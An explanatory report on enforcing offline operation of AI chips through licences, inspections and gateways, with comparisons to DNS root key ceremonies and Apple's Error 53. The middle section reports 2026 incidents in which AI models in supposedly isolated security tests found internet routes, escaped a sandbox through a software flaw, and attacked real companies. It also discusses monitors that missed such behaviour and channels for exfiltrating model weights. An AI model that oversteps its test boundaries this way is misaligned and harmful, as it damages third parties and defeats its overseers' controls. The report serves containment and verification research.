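The work is about the same for one chip as for thousands, so it burdens small owners most. With weekly deliveries, a hospital with a single GPU would spend 208 hours a year on that chip, while a site with 10,000 chips would spend just over a minute a year on each.

The last column assumes the chip is always busy. The allowance is measured in operations, not days, so a lightly used chip could run on a one-week licence for months.

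If a licence arrives late, the chip stops but is not damaged. Ansari describes a gentler version from RAND, in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. That might be enough to save unfinished work.

Power cuts would be a bigger nuisance, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. An air-gapped site would then have to wait for a courier to take new random numbers to the authorizer and bring back licences. The same reset protects very well against theft, because a thief has to unplug the chip to take it.

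Air-gapped sites may also object to letting the random numbers out, because random numbers look just like encrypted data and a guard who checked the drive couldn't tell which it contained. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of output, presumably per chip. That seems low for 10,000 blocks, since 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each make 160 kilobytes. At that size, a site with 10,000 chips would send out 1.6 gigabytes at each renewal, and the output of 44 renewals would be large enough to hold a 70-gigabyte model.

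An earlier design needs less outgoing data. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed adding licences to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than the last one it used. The owner of an air-gapped site sends the regulator a list of chip IDs, and the regulator can issue several licences in advance. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which at 1.7 billion cycles per second is about a week of continuous use.

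An owner can hoard licences issued in advance and keep the chips running long after the regulator has stopped approving new ones. Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before they get more, but this means data has to leave the site again. The embedded design largely prevents hoarding because each licence works only with the number a block has just generated.

### Who signs the licences

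*Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, with much the same power as the operator of a remote kill switch of the kind Nvidia opposes. Ansari expects many countries to reject such a system because it would give enormous leverage to whichever state controlled the licences.

In the 2024 paper, Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because a refusal could bring them bad publicity. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Under a two-thirds rule with nine regulators, approving a chip would take six signatures, so any four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign. Ansari notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

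If the only aim is to prevent theft, the owner could hold the key and wouldn't have to trust anyone else. This would not protect against a dishonest owner.

### What could defeat it, and what exists so far

Petrie concedes that the system depends on keeping the signing keys safe. A thief could use them to license any chip, and destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Keeping backups in several places protects against destruction but gives thieves more targets. Splitting the signing among several parties makes theft harder because a thief would need several keys. The public key is built into the circuit, so a chip can't switch to a new one after a theft. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

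The supply chain is another weakness, because someone could secretly alter the blocks during design or manufacturing to bypass or misuse them. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging them. This would have a good chance of catching a change to a whole production run, but could easily miss one made to a few chips.

Petrie mainly aims to resist a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. He treats resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal. A state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. An offline GPU would need to meet a stricter standard in one respect, because its owner may want to unlock only one.

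Nobody appears to have built a chip with embedded off-switches, and Petrie expects that designing one and replacing older chips would take years. The firmware version should be much quicker to develop. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months, but no manufacturer seems to have released one.

Forzani's kill switch, from April 2026, is the closest later prototype. It is a detailed circuit description that Forzani tested with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the speed of a modern GPU, and the module would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. These results suggest cryptographic checks can be fast and need little chip area. But they come from a single module that waits for a message, so they don't show whether thousands of blocks could work together.

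Two other recent projects are less closely related to embedded off-switches. *WADJET* (2026) concerns authorizing whole jobs on accelerators built from FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than halting a chip whose permission has run out. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes Nvidia's Sentry, which can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds if they cross a security boundary. Sentry has to detect a violation before it can respond.

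### Making renewal depend on an inspection

The off-switch could enforce a rule against network connections if the authorizer renewed a licence only after someone had inspected the machine. The 2024 firmware proposal comes close to this by recommending unannounced inspections to look for tampering and confirm that chips are where they should be. The regulator could stop licensing any that were missing. For an offline GPU, inspectors would also check for network cards, radios and cables.

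*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a design in which the monitoring processor would block the accelerator unless it received a firmware update about every three months. The authorities could shorten or lengthen that period. An inspector could visit on the same schedule and issue the next licence.

This hybrid has no connection sensor, so plugging in the wrong cable wouldn't destroy anything. If the owner turned inspectors away, the chip would stop working within a few months, without anyone having to seize it.

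The weakness of inspections is that an owner could go online between visits. If an owner went online for nine days out of 90, one visit on a random day would have a 10% chance of catching them, and three visits would have about a 27% chance. A visit would almost never coincide with the minute or so it takes to copy out a model. Inspectors would need evidence that lasts, such as a tamper-evident seal over each network port. One visit could then reveal a connection made weeks earlier, unless the owner had managed to replace the seal.

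Inspectors could check a random sample of chips at a large site, but the cost of a visit is harder to justify for a buyer with one GPU. Taking the GPU to an inspector's office wouldn't work with the embedded design, because the chip would lose its new allowance when unplugged for the journey home. The chip would need to keep its allowance in memory that survives a loss of power and that the owner can't rewrite. Without such memory, every power cut would also require a new licence, with or without another inspection.

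## AI test systems in 2026 that were wrongly believed to be offline

In the summer of 2026, four AI companies learned that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests that should have been offline. The test machines had an open route to the internet, in at least one case since January, and nobody noticed until July. Offline GPUs ought to help with accidental connections like this, which nobody is trying to hide, but they might have missed this one because it was at the test machines rather than the GPUs.

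### How the tests were isolated

On 30 July, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its model Claude, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated company's machines and find hidden information. Each time, the model found the open route to the internet and attacked real systems while trying to complete its exercise.

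The isolation depended on network settings in Irregular's environment. Anthropic also told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but this did not enforce the settings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on the network settings as a single layer of defence.

In one exercise, the software container the model worked in had a direct internet connection. In two others, the model could reach the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack.

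Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. Irregular usually checks for such overlaps, but its initial review missed this one. This fits only part of Anthropic's account, in which the four incidents came from four different exercises. The shared name explains why some models attacked that website, but not why they could reach it.

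Problems at Irregular, which tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, left all four companies wrongly believing that the tests were offline. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of a break-in during exercises that should have been isolated. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests (CNA, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

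It is less clear what settings each company expected. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection, and calls it both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". The first term means that someone chose the wrong setting, while the second means that the two companies had different settings in mind. Irregular has said that the Gemini test wasn't supposed to have internet access. But *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that such tests typically have internet access, and that the companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Gold's source likewise said that some test environments have limited internet access to imitate real attacks.

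An offline GPU's connection sensor can reveal a wrong setting only if the people who install it agree that the machine should be offline. If Irregular's engineers thought that a test needed the internet, they would have used ordinary hardware or turned the sensor off.

### What revealed the error

Anthropic found the open connection by searching its own records, not through an alarm. It decided to search after OpenAI disclosed a different incident on 21 July, in which OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

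The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

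Reading a sample of transcripts was unlikely to reveal the problem. The July search found six runs that had reached and attacked real systems, or about one in every 23,500 runs. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has about a 4% chance of including one. Irregular says the break-ins usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks anyway.

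The open route would have been much easier to find than the few runs that misused it. Before each test, someone could have tried to contact an outside address from every machine in the environment. Testing only the model's own machine might have missed the route where it ran through the target machines.

### Where a sensor would have triggered

A GPU that disabled itself on detecting a network could not have been used in these tests, because the model runs on GPUs in one place and sends commands over a network to the machines it is supposed to attack. Anthropic's new rules for testers reflect this arrangement by normally allowing only one outside connection, to the model's API, the service through which other software communicates with the model. A sensor on the GPU, in its host or at the edge of its tray would have triggered as soon as someone connected the servers, which would have prevented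 the harm by preventing the test.

The edge of the test environment was the boundary that mattered, and that environment may not have contained a GPU. At least part of the edge was probably in a public cloud, because one model attacked unrelated organisations' machines at network addresses close to its target's. A cloud provider's customers share cables and switches, so a sensor that detected a connected cable would trigger all the time. The sensor would have to detect traffic to addresses outside an approved list.

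Anthropic numbers each model's actions in its timelines, which makes it possible to estimate how much warning such a sensor would have given.

| Model | Route to the internet | Outside contact by action | First serious harm | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Indirect, from inside the exercise | 30 | About action 1,395: publishes malicious software | About 1,365 actions |
| Internal research model | Through the target machines | 597 | Action 772: starts breaking into other organisations' systems | 175 actions |
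| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct | 1,816 | By action 1,838: attacks a real company | At most 22 actions |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Through the target machines | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The Opus 4.7 figures come from one of four runs that attacked the same company. Each run in the four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, the sensor would have given at least seven hours' warning for Mythos 5 and more than an hour for the research model, but no more than about 22 minutes for Opus 4.7. The warning for Opus 4.7 could have been much shorter, because Anthropic doesn't say exactly when the attack began within those 22 actions. A sensor that cut the connection within seconds would probably have prevented most of the harm in these three incidents. One that detected the open route without waiting for traffic could have stopped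 all four tests before the first action.

Meta, OpenAI and Google have published too little about the timing of their cases to support a similar estimate. A sensor at the edge of the environment should have triggered in these cases too, since all of them involved unintended internet access, but it is unclear how long before the harm it would have done so.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the outside systems as simulated, based on that reasoning. A network sensor would avoid this error because it only registers where traffic goes. But Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour, so the sensor's advantage over monitoring software may be small.

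An offline GPU could have worked if the whole exercise had run in one sealed rack that held the GPUs, their hosts and the simulated targets and had no external network port. A wrong software setting could not then have opened a route to the internet. If someone had added a cable, the sensor would have triggered before the test began.

The model and the exercise belong to different companies, so either Anthropic would have to give Irregular a copy of an unreleased model, or Irregular would have to install its exercises on Anthropic's hardware. The second option looks safer, because a leaked exercise would do less damage than a leaked model. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Completing 1,000 ten-hour exercises in 72 hours would mean running about 140 at a time, which a large rack of accelerators could perhaps handle.

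### Tests that need the internet

Some tests deliberately connect models to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models access to the open internet in the tests described in its *Incident Report*. OpenAI explains that this let the models download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The models were allowed to attack only the simulated networks, but they had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, and some took unauthorised actions involving outside accounts and services.

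A GPU that disables itself when connected to a network would be useless for such a test because the institute needed to distinguish permitted traffic from forbidden traffic. A download and an attack can use the same cable, and sometimes the same website.

The institute's test began on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, the January incident in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for about seven months. One possible reason is that people monitor a connection less closely when they think it doesn't exist. Two cases can't establish that, and the tests differed in other ways, but a buyer who trusted an offline GPU to detect every connection might likewise stop checking the network.

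OpenAI's incident of 21 July fits neither group. The environment was supposed to be isolated and nobody had left it open by mistake, but the models reached the internet through a software flaw. There must still have been a physical path to the internet, which a sealed machine with no cable or radio would not have had.

### What the companies changed

Irregular disabled the affected exercise. It plans to document each test's settings with its customers and to check fictional names again before each run, because someone could register a matching website. Irregular has also cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. This makes the rule much simpler to enforce, but Irregular says it also makes the exercises a less realistic measure of what a model could help attackers do, because real attackers use the internet.

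Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them with several new measures:

- Testers should verify the network settings before every evaluation.
- They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment, before the main test.
- They should confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model whose target is unavailable may look for another one.
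- Instructions should forbid the model to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- For its own tests, Anthropic built software that detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The last measure is close to what an offline GPU would do, except that it leaves the hardware intact. Ending a run loses at most a day or two of work, and the operator can correct the setting and start again. Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used without compromising anything outside. If any of these involved a network connection, a destructive trigger would have ruined the company's hardware over a harmless mistake.

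### Older cases: election systems and Stuxnet

False air gaps predate the AI test systems of 2026. In August 2019, the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Motherboard that researchers had found 35 election systems online in ten US states, although officials and the manufacturer had insisted that such systems were never connected to the internet. Counties used them to receive vote totals by modem on election night, which should have required a connection for only a few minutes at a time, but some had been online for more than a year.

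As with the AI tests, the people vouching for the isolation had often not set it up. Kevin Skoglund, one of the researchers, said that the vendor had sometimes installed the systems without oversight, and that officials denied any connection because they didn't know better. The researchers exposed the mistake from outside by scanning the public internet for the vendor's equipment. Such a scan can show that a system is online, but showing that one is offline takes more elaborate methods, such as the witnessed ceremonies that protect the internet's root keys.

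The manufacturer, Election Systems & Software, replied that only a firewall was exposed to the internet and that the election system behind it wasn't reachable. The researchers considered this a connection, since an attacker who got through the firewall could reach the system. A sensor at the system's own network port would also have registered a connection, because it would have detected the cable to the firewall. But a trigger that permanently disabled the equipment would have done so the first time a county used it as intended, on election night. A timer that disconnected the modem after a few minutes would have suited these systems better.

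Stuxnet is a harder case because the air gap may have been real. Security researchers discovered this malicious software in 2010. It had sabotaged uranium enrichment machines at Natanz, Iran, and by outside estimates may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and Stuxnet most likely got in on a USB drive someone carried inside.

A network sensor would have detected nothing, because the plant stayed offline throughout and the software needed no outside instructions to do its damage. To stop it, a device would have to treat a USB drive as a forbidden connection, but offline machines depend on such drives for new data and software. Petrie's hand-carried licences would probably also arrive on USB drives, as would signed updates to an offline pod's list of approved chips. The chip could reject a licence with an invalid signature, but an ordinary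 host would have to read the drive first. A separate reader that accepted only short signed messages would make the licences safer to deliver, but somebody would still have to bring in a 70-gigabyte model on a drive.

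## The internet's root key ceremonies: showing witnesses that a machine is offline

About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in a secure room in California or Virginia to use the most important key in the internet's naming system. They use it on hardware that is supposed to be offline, in front of witnesses and cameras, and then publish the records. The companies whose AI tests went wrong in 2026 had assumed their test machines were isolated. The ceremony organizers try to show outsiders that their machines are isolated, and an owner of offline GPUs might have to do the same.

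### Why the key can stay offline

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let a *resolver* (a server that looks up names for users) check that nobody has forged an answer. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the list that covers endings such as .org. Resolvers accept the root's signatures because they already have the public half of one key, the *Key Signing Key* (KSK). The private half is stored in tamper-responsive HSMs, the same class of device as IBM's cards.

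CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that two organisations share the signing. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the KSK, which signs only other keys. The company Verisign operates a second key, which signs everything else and must sign again whenever the root's data changes. The KSK is therefore needed much less often. Under the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, one ceremony normally produces the signatures for a whole quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so there is some overlap if a change comes late.

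This division of labour makes the air gap easy to maintain, because the key can stay in a safe for three months between uses. An AI accelerator is worth buying only if it computes most of the time, so its owner has to show that the machine is offline while it runs, which is much harder.

### One ceremony from start to finish

Ceremony 62 took place in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), its purpose was to sign Verisign's keys for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two old HSMs. IANA's procedure divides control of the equipment among several people:

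| Person | What they control or do |
|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Runs the ceremony and has a guard key that every deposit box requires |
| First safe controller | Has the combination to the safe with the HSMs |
| Second safe controller | Has the combination to the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto Officers, seven per site | Each has the other key to one deposit box, which contains credentials for the HSM |
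| Internal witness | Accompanies the administrator into the room and attests that everyone followed the procedure |
| External witnesses | Observe and attest, but have no access of their own |

The Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for ICANN or Verisign. At least three attend each ceremony, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. The signing then goes roughly as follows:

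1. The safe controllers open the safes, and the administrator and the Crypto Officers open the deposit boxes with their two keys.
2. They take the HSM and the credentials out of tamper-evident packaging.
3. They start the signing computer from an operating system that IANA also publishes.
4. The Crypto Officers' credentials activate the HSM.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive or similar medium.
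6. Someone from Verisign reads out the request's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Alternatively, the computer checks the request against the previous one.
7. The HSM signs the request, and the administrator copies the result to portable media.
8. The administrator deactivates the HSM. Anything that has to leave the building goes into a sealed bag while an internal witness watches.

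Accounts of the ceremonies generally describe the signing computer as a laptop with no hard drive and no network connection. Without storage, it can't keep any data from one ceremony to the next, and nobody can secretly install software on it in between.

People who weren't in the room can check part of this. For Ceremony 62, IANA published footage from three cameras, the script with the participants' annotations, logs from the computer and an HSM, and the operating system with its hash. Anyone can download the operating system and compare it with the one from the February ceremony, which has the same version number. But the hash shows only that the published file is intact. Viewers need the footage and script to check that the laptop ran it. Video can't show that a laptop contains no hidden radio, so viewers rely on whoever inspected the hardware for that.

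Only the computer and the HSM are air-gapped. Equipment a few steps away is connected to the outside world, because IANA broadcasts the ceremony live and the person from Verisign may be on a loudspeaker phone. This boundary is sensible, but the ceremony as a whole isn't offline.

Departures from the script are common. One Crypto Officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that a ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. A recorded exception probably reassures a witness more than a perfect record does, because it suggests that somebody was paying attention.

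According to Filip's slides, a ceremony in May 2022 took 14 people six hours, or 84 hours of labour. Four of those a year would take 336 hours. As with hand-carried licences, this would burden small owners most.

### The safe that wouldn't open

Ceremony 40 was scheduled for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. During routine maintenance the day before, staff found a fault in one of the mechanisms that protect the safes. The fault did not threaten the contents, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), but it kept staff out of one safe. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), Kim Davies, who runs IANA, raised the possibility of moving the ceremony to Culpeper, Virginia, which has a complete replica of the El Segundo facility.

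Repairs began on the morning of Friday 14 February. On Saturday afternoon, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed. The ceremony started that evening, about three days late. Even with their tools and authority, the safe's owners had needed more than a day to open it, which is some evidence that it would also have delayed a burglar.

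Nobody outside noticed, because the schedule allows for delays. IANA's 2022 rules require a ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers, and this one still took place 45 days before 1 April. The fault was a kind of false trigger, in which a protective mechanism shut out the people it was supposed to admit. It delayed the ceremony by only a few days because the mechanism just locked the door. If it had destroyed the safe's contents, ICANN would have had to depend on the Virginia site until it could replace the equipment.

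The pandemic caused a different problem two months later. A ceremony requires only three of the seven Crypto Officers, which allows for absences. If each officer had a 10% chance of missing a ceremony (an invented figure), independently of the others, fewer than three would attend about once in 5,700 ceremonies. But in April 2020 the absences weren't independent, because the pandemic kept people away everywhere. Four officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff also generated signatures for three calendar quarters instead of one, according to the list in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

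This was a reasonable way to keep the internet working, but it weakened the separation of roles because, for that ceremony, the organisation under observation had keys that outsiders normally keep from it. Any inspection regime for AI hardware would need a rule for such emergencies, since they would benefit an owner who wanted fewer witnesses.

### Replacing the HSMs and the key

ICANN says it had to generate a new key, KSK-2024, because it was upgrading to new HSMs. IANA's list shows successor HSMs arriving in April and July 2024, but the log from August 2026 still comes from an old-model HSM that IANA introduced in February 2023.

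New HSMs go through a scripted test before they enter service, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) includes footage of one such test. When staff later set up an HSM, they compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with the records from that test. This should reveal whether someone swapped the HSM in storage, but it can't reveal a change made at the factory, before the records began.

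To retire an HSM, staff erase it, trigger its tamper response and verify that it has reset. The 2022 procedure makes physical destruction optional, but IANA does it anyway, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes certificates for two units destroyed in April. IANA seems to be in no hurry to destroy erased units, since it erased its first four HSMs in 2016 and destroyed them in 2019. The delay makes sense because an HSM's value is in its keys, which are already gone by then.

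The root began using KSK-2024 on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The German newsletter Domain Brief, in *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found no major disruption but two user reports of trouble. One administrator's older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which delayed email, and another user's router firmware recognised only the old key. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

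At the August ceremony, the staff prepared for problems with the change by producing four sets of signatures: one for going ahead, one for postponing the change and two for backing out of it at different stages. In an emergency, people can't sign with an offline key within minutes, so they have to sign the likely responses in advance.

An offline GPU could have a problem like the router's. Most resolvers can learn a new root key automatically, trusting it once they have seen it online for 30 days. A GPU that never goes online can't do this, so if it checks signed licences or updates, its maker has to deliver new keys by hand or build in a key that can never change, as Petrie's off-switch does.

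### A procedure for checking an air gap

The ceremonies and the failures of 2026 suggest a general procedure. The example here is a tray that contains a GPU and its host.

1. **Fix the boundary.** The owner and the inspector agree in writing that it is, say, the metal case of the tray. Irregular and its customers may never have agreed on what their test environments were supposed to block.
2. **List every interface inside it.** This includes network ports, radios, the management port, USB sockets and links to other accelerators. The inspector opens the case and compares the parts with the manufacturer's list, because software may not report a part that somebody has disabled or hidden.
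3. **Remove each interface, or seal it.** Removal is better, because a seal doesn't stop anyone from using the port.
4. **Measure.** With the machine running, the inspector looks for radio signals, traces every cable that crosses the boundary and tries to contact an outside address. This can catch mistakes in the list, but a radio that stays silent during the test will pass.
5. **Control the media.** Someone records every drive that goes in or out and checks the files against hashes that arrived by another route, such as the phone call in the ceremony. The check confirms where a file came from, not that it is harmless.
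6. **Monitor until the next inspection.** Seals, cameras, alarms and a rule that nobody enters alone all help to show that the findings still hold.

The last step tends to get the least attention, although it covers almost all of the time. A clean inspection shows the machine's state only at that moment, and somebody could connect a cable an hour later. The two ceremonies in El Segundo in 2026 had about nine hours of scheduled work in total, or 0.1% of the year. For the rest of the year, the evidence that nobody touched the HSMs comes from bags, safes and access records.

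A machine in regular use also changes, which can undo its isolation. In the programme of the Southern California Linux Expo, SCALE (2026), one speaker argues that software updates, data transfers and monitoring each slowly bring connectivity back into an isolated network. The HSMs largely avoid this because they sit unused for most of the year. A busy GPU would need new models, data and drivers, and each delivery could break the air gap. Nguyen (2026), in *Air-Gapped*, a sponsored paper from the security training company SANS, similarly describes isolation as something an operator has to keep maintaining.

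### How many machines to inspect

Nobody can hold a ceremony for each of 100,000 accelerators, so inspectors would check a random sample. The earlier formula for random inspections needs one more term, d, the probability that inspectors recognise an altered machine. If a fraction p of the machines is altered, the chance that n inspections find nothing is:

(1 − p × d)ⁿ

Suppose that 1% of the machines are altered and inspectors examine 300. If they always recognise an alteration, the chance of missing every one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result gets much worse if they don't:

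| Altered machines that inspectors recognise | Chance that 300 inspections find none | Inspections needed to reduce it to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 299 |
| Half | 22% | 598 |
| One in ten | 74% | 2,995 |

If inspectors can't recognise the alteration, no number of inspections will help, so better training or equipment may be more useful than a larger sample. Inspectors also need to keep the owner from learning in advance which machines they will check, because the owner could then move the altered ones elsewhere.

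Sampling is good at limiting how many machines are altered, but one altered machine can break an air gap. If ten machines in a cluster of 100,000 had hidden radios, inspecting 300 machines would miss all ten 97% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require opening about 26,000 machines. A handful of altered machines is acceptable if the goal is to stop a secret training run on thousands of chips, but not if it is to keep a model from leaving the building, because the other machines could send their data out through an altered one.

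### Recording what crosses a cluster's boundary

A large cluster has far fewer cables to the outside than machines, so inspectors could cover every one of those cables. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway that all of these cables would pass through. The cluster would keep serving customers and would be air-gapped except for the links that the gateway records.

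The gateway hashes all the data going in and out and sends the inspector only the hashes, which in practice reveal nothing about customers' questions or the model's answers. The owner has to keep the data. If the inspector later asks about a particular hour, the owner submits that hour's data to a separate secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and reruns the computations. If the owner had sent something undeclared, the submitted data would either reveal it or fail to match the hashes.

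The owner could still try to hide information in the technical details of the traffic, so the gateway overwrites the details that senders can normally choose and releases the traffic on a fixed schedule. Some of the replacement values have to be random. If either side picked them alone, it could use them to send messages, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

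Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. This would help rival governments, which would struggle to agree on a chip that neither had tampered with.

The largest remaining leak in the design is the model's own answers, which could carry up to 40 megabits per second of hidden data out of a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is fast enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the owner controls all the answers. Cankaya and colleagues think that exact replay of the computations could greatly reduce the rate. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits per day, so extracting the same model that way would take more than 20 million years.

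Nobody has tested the whole gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link, although they point to existing hardware that does similar work at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A finished gateway would produce evidence for later use but wouldn't block a theft in progress. It would also work only if data had no other way out of the building, which the team leaves to physical monitoring. The six-step procedure would still be necessary for everything the gateway doesn't cover.

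AI companies have a more immediate reason to want something less strict than a full air gap. A third-party summary of a conference talk by Anthropic's Ziyad Edher, *So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (Edher, 2026), describes a true air gap as impractical when researchers work remotely. Anthropic's approach relies on its models taking up terabytes while legitimate traffic out of the cluster runs at megabytes per second. Roy Rinberg and four co-authors describe the resulting policy as a limit on uploads.

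The limit works better for larger models. At one megabyte per second, copying out a 70-gigabyte model takes 19 hours, while a two-terabyte model takes 23 days, which gives the company far more time to notice. For an AI developer, this is probably better than an offline GPU, since researchers can keep working and a mistake doesn't destroy anything. However, the company has to trust whoever sets the limit, which an inspector dealing with a dishonest owner couldn't do.

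Even a computer with no connections can leak small amounts of data, so nobody can certify that an air gap is complete. At one bit per second, a 2,048-bit key would leak in 34 minutes, while a 70-gigabyte model would take almost 18,000 years.

Inspectors could defend a claim that specifies a boundary, a date and the fastest leak they couldn't rule out. For the GPU tray, they might claim that on the day of the inspection, no link across the case could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, the 70-gigabyte model would take nearly 18 years to leak, but a short password could leak in less than a second.

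## Apple's Error 53: when the trigger punishes an honest owner

When a root key ceremony departs from its script, the people in the room record it and carry on, but an automatic trigger can't make that kind of judgement. In 2015 and early 2016, thousands of iPhones and iPads stopped working because a check in Apple's software found a problem with the fingerprint sensor. Many of their owners had only paid someone to replace a cracked screen.

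### A repair that looked like an attack

The sensor, called Touch ID, was in the home button. It protected much of the phone's sensitive information and approved payments, so a fake one could have been useful to a thief. Apple's operating system, iOS, therefore checked that the sensor matched the phone's other components. *Error 53* (Griffin, 2016) explains that repairers without Apple's authorisation sometimes swapped the sensor while fixing a screen, and the owner might not know.

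The phone could go on working for months after such a repair. It failed when the owner used a computer to install iOS 8 or iOS 9, or to restore the factory settings. It then showed the message "Error 53" and "ceased to operate entirely", according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018). *Apple Apologizes, Releases Update to Fix Broken iPhones* (Cipriani, 2016) reports that Apple had previously only turned off Touch ID after these repairs, and that it gave no warning before iOS 9 made the response harsher. The court's facts include complete failures from before February 2015, well before iOS 9, so the change may have been less sudden than the article suggests.

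Whether these were false triggers depends on what counts as tampering. The check often correctly detected that someone had changed the part but treated the change as an attack, a mistake that a more accurate sensor wouldn't have prevented. eWEEK's *Apple Responds to Reports of Disabled iPhones After Third-Party Repairs* mentions owners who said they got the error on phones that nobody had repaired. If they were right, those were false triggers by any definition.

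### Apple's two explanations

Apple at first defended Error 53 as the result of "security checks designed to protect our customers". Its statement described a check that disabled Touch ID and Apple Pay, which is much milder than what happened to the phones. John Gruber, a blogger who writes about Apple, argues in Griffin's article that the milder response was correct, and that a phone that can't trust its sensor should turn off those two features and tell the owner why.

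On 18 February 2016, ten days after that article, Apple apologised and gave a different explanation. It said the check that had disabled customers' phones was a factory test and "was not intended to affect customers". Nvidia similarly released a driver containing code meant for internal use, but that mistake briefly stopped its mining limiter from triggering when it should have.

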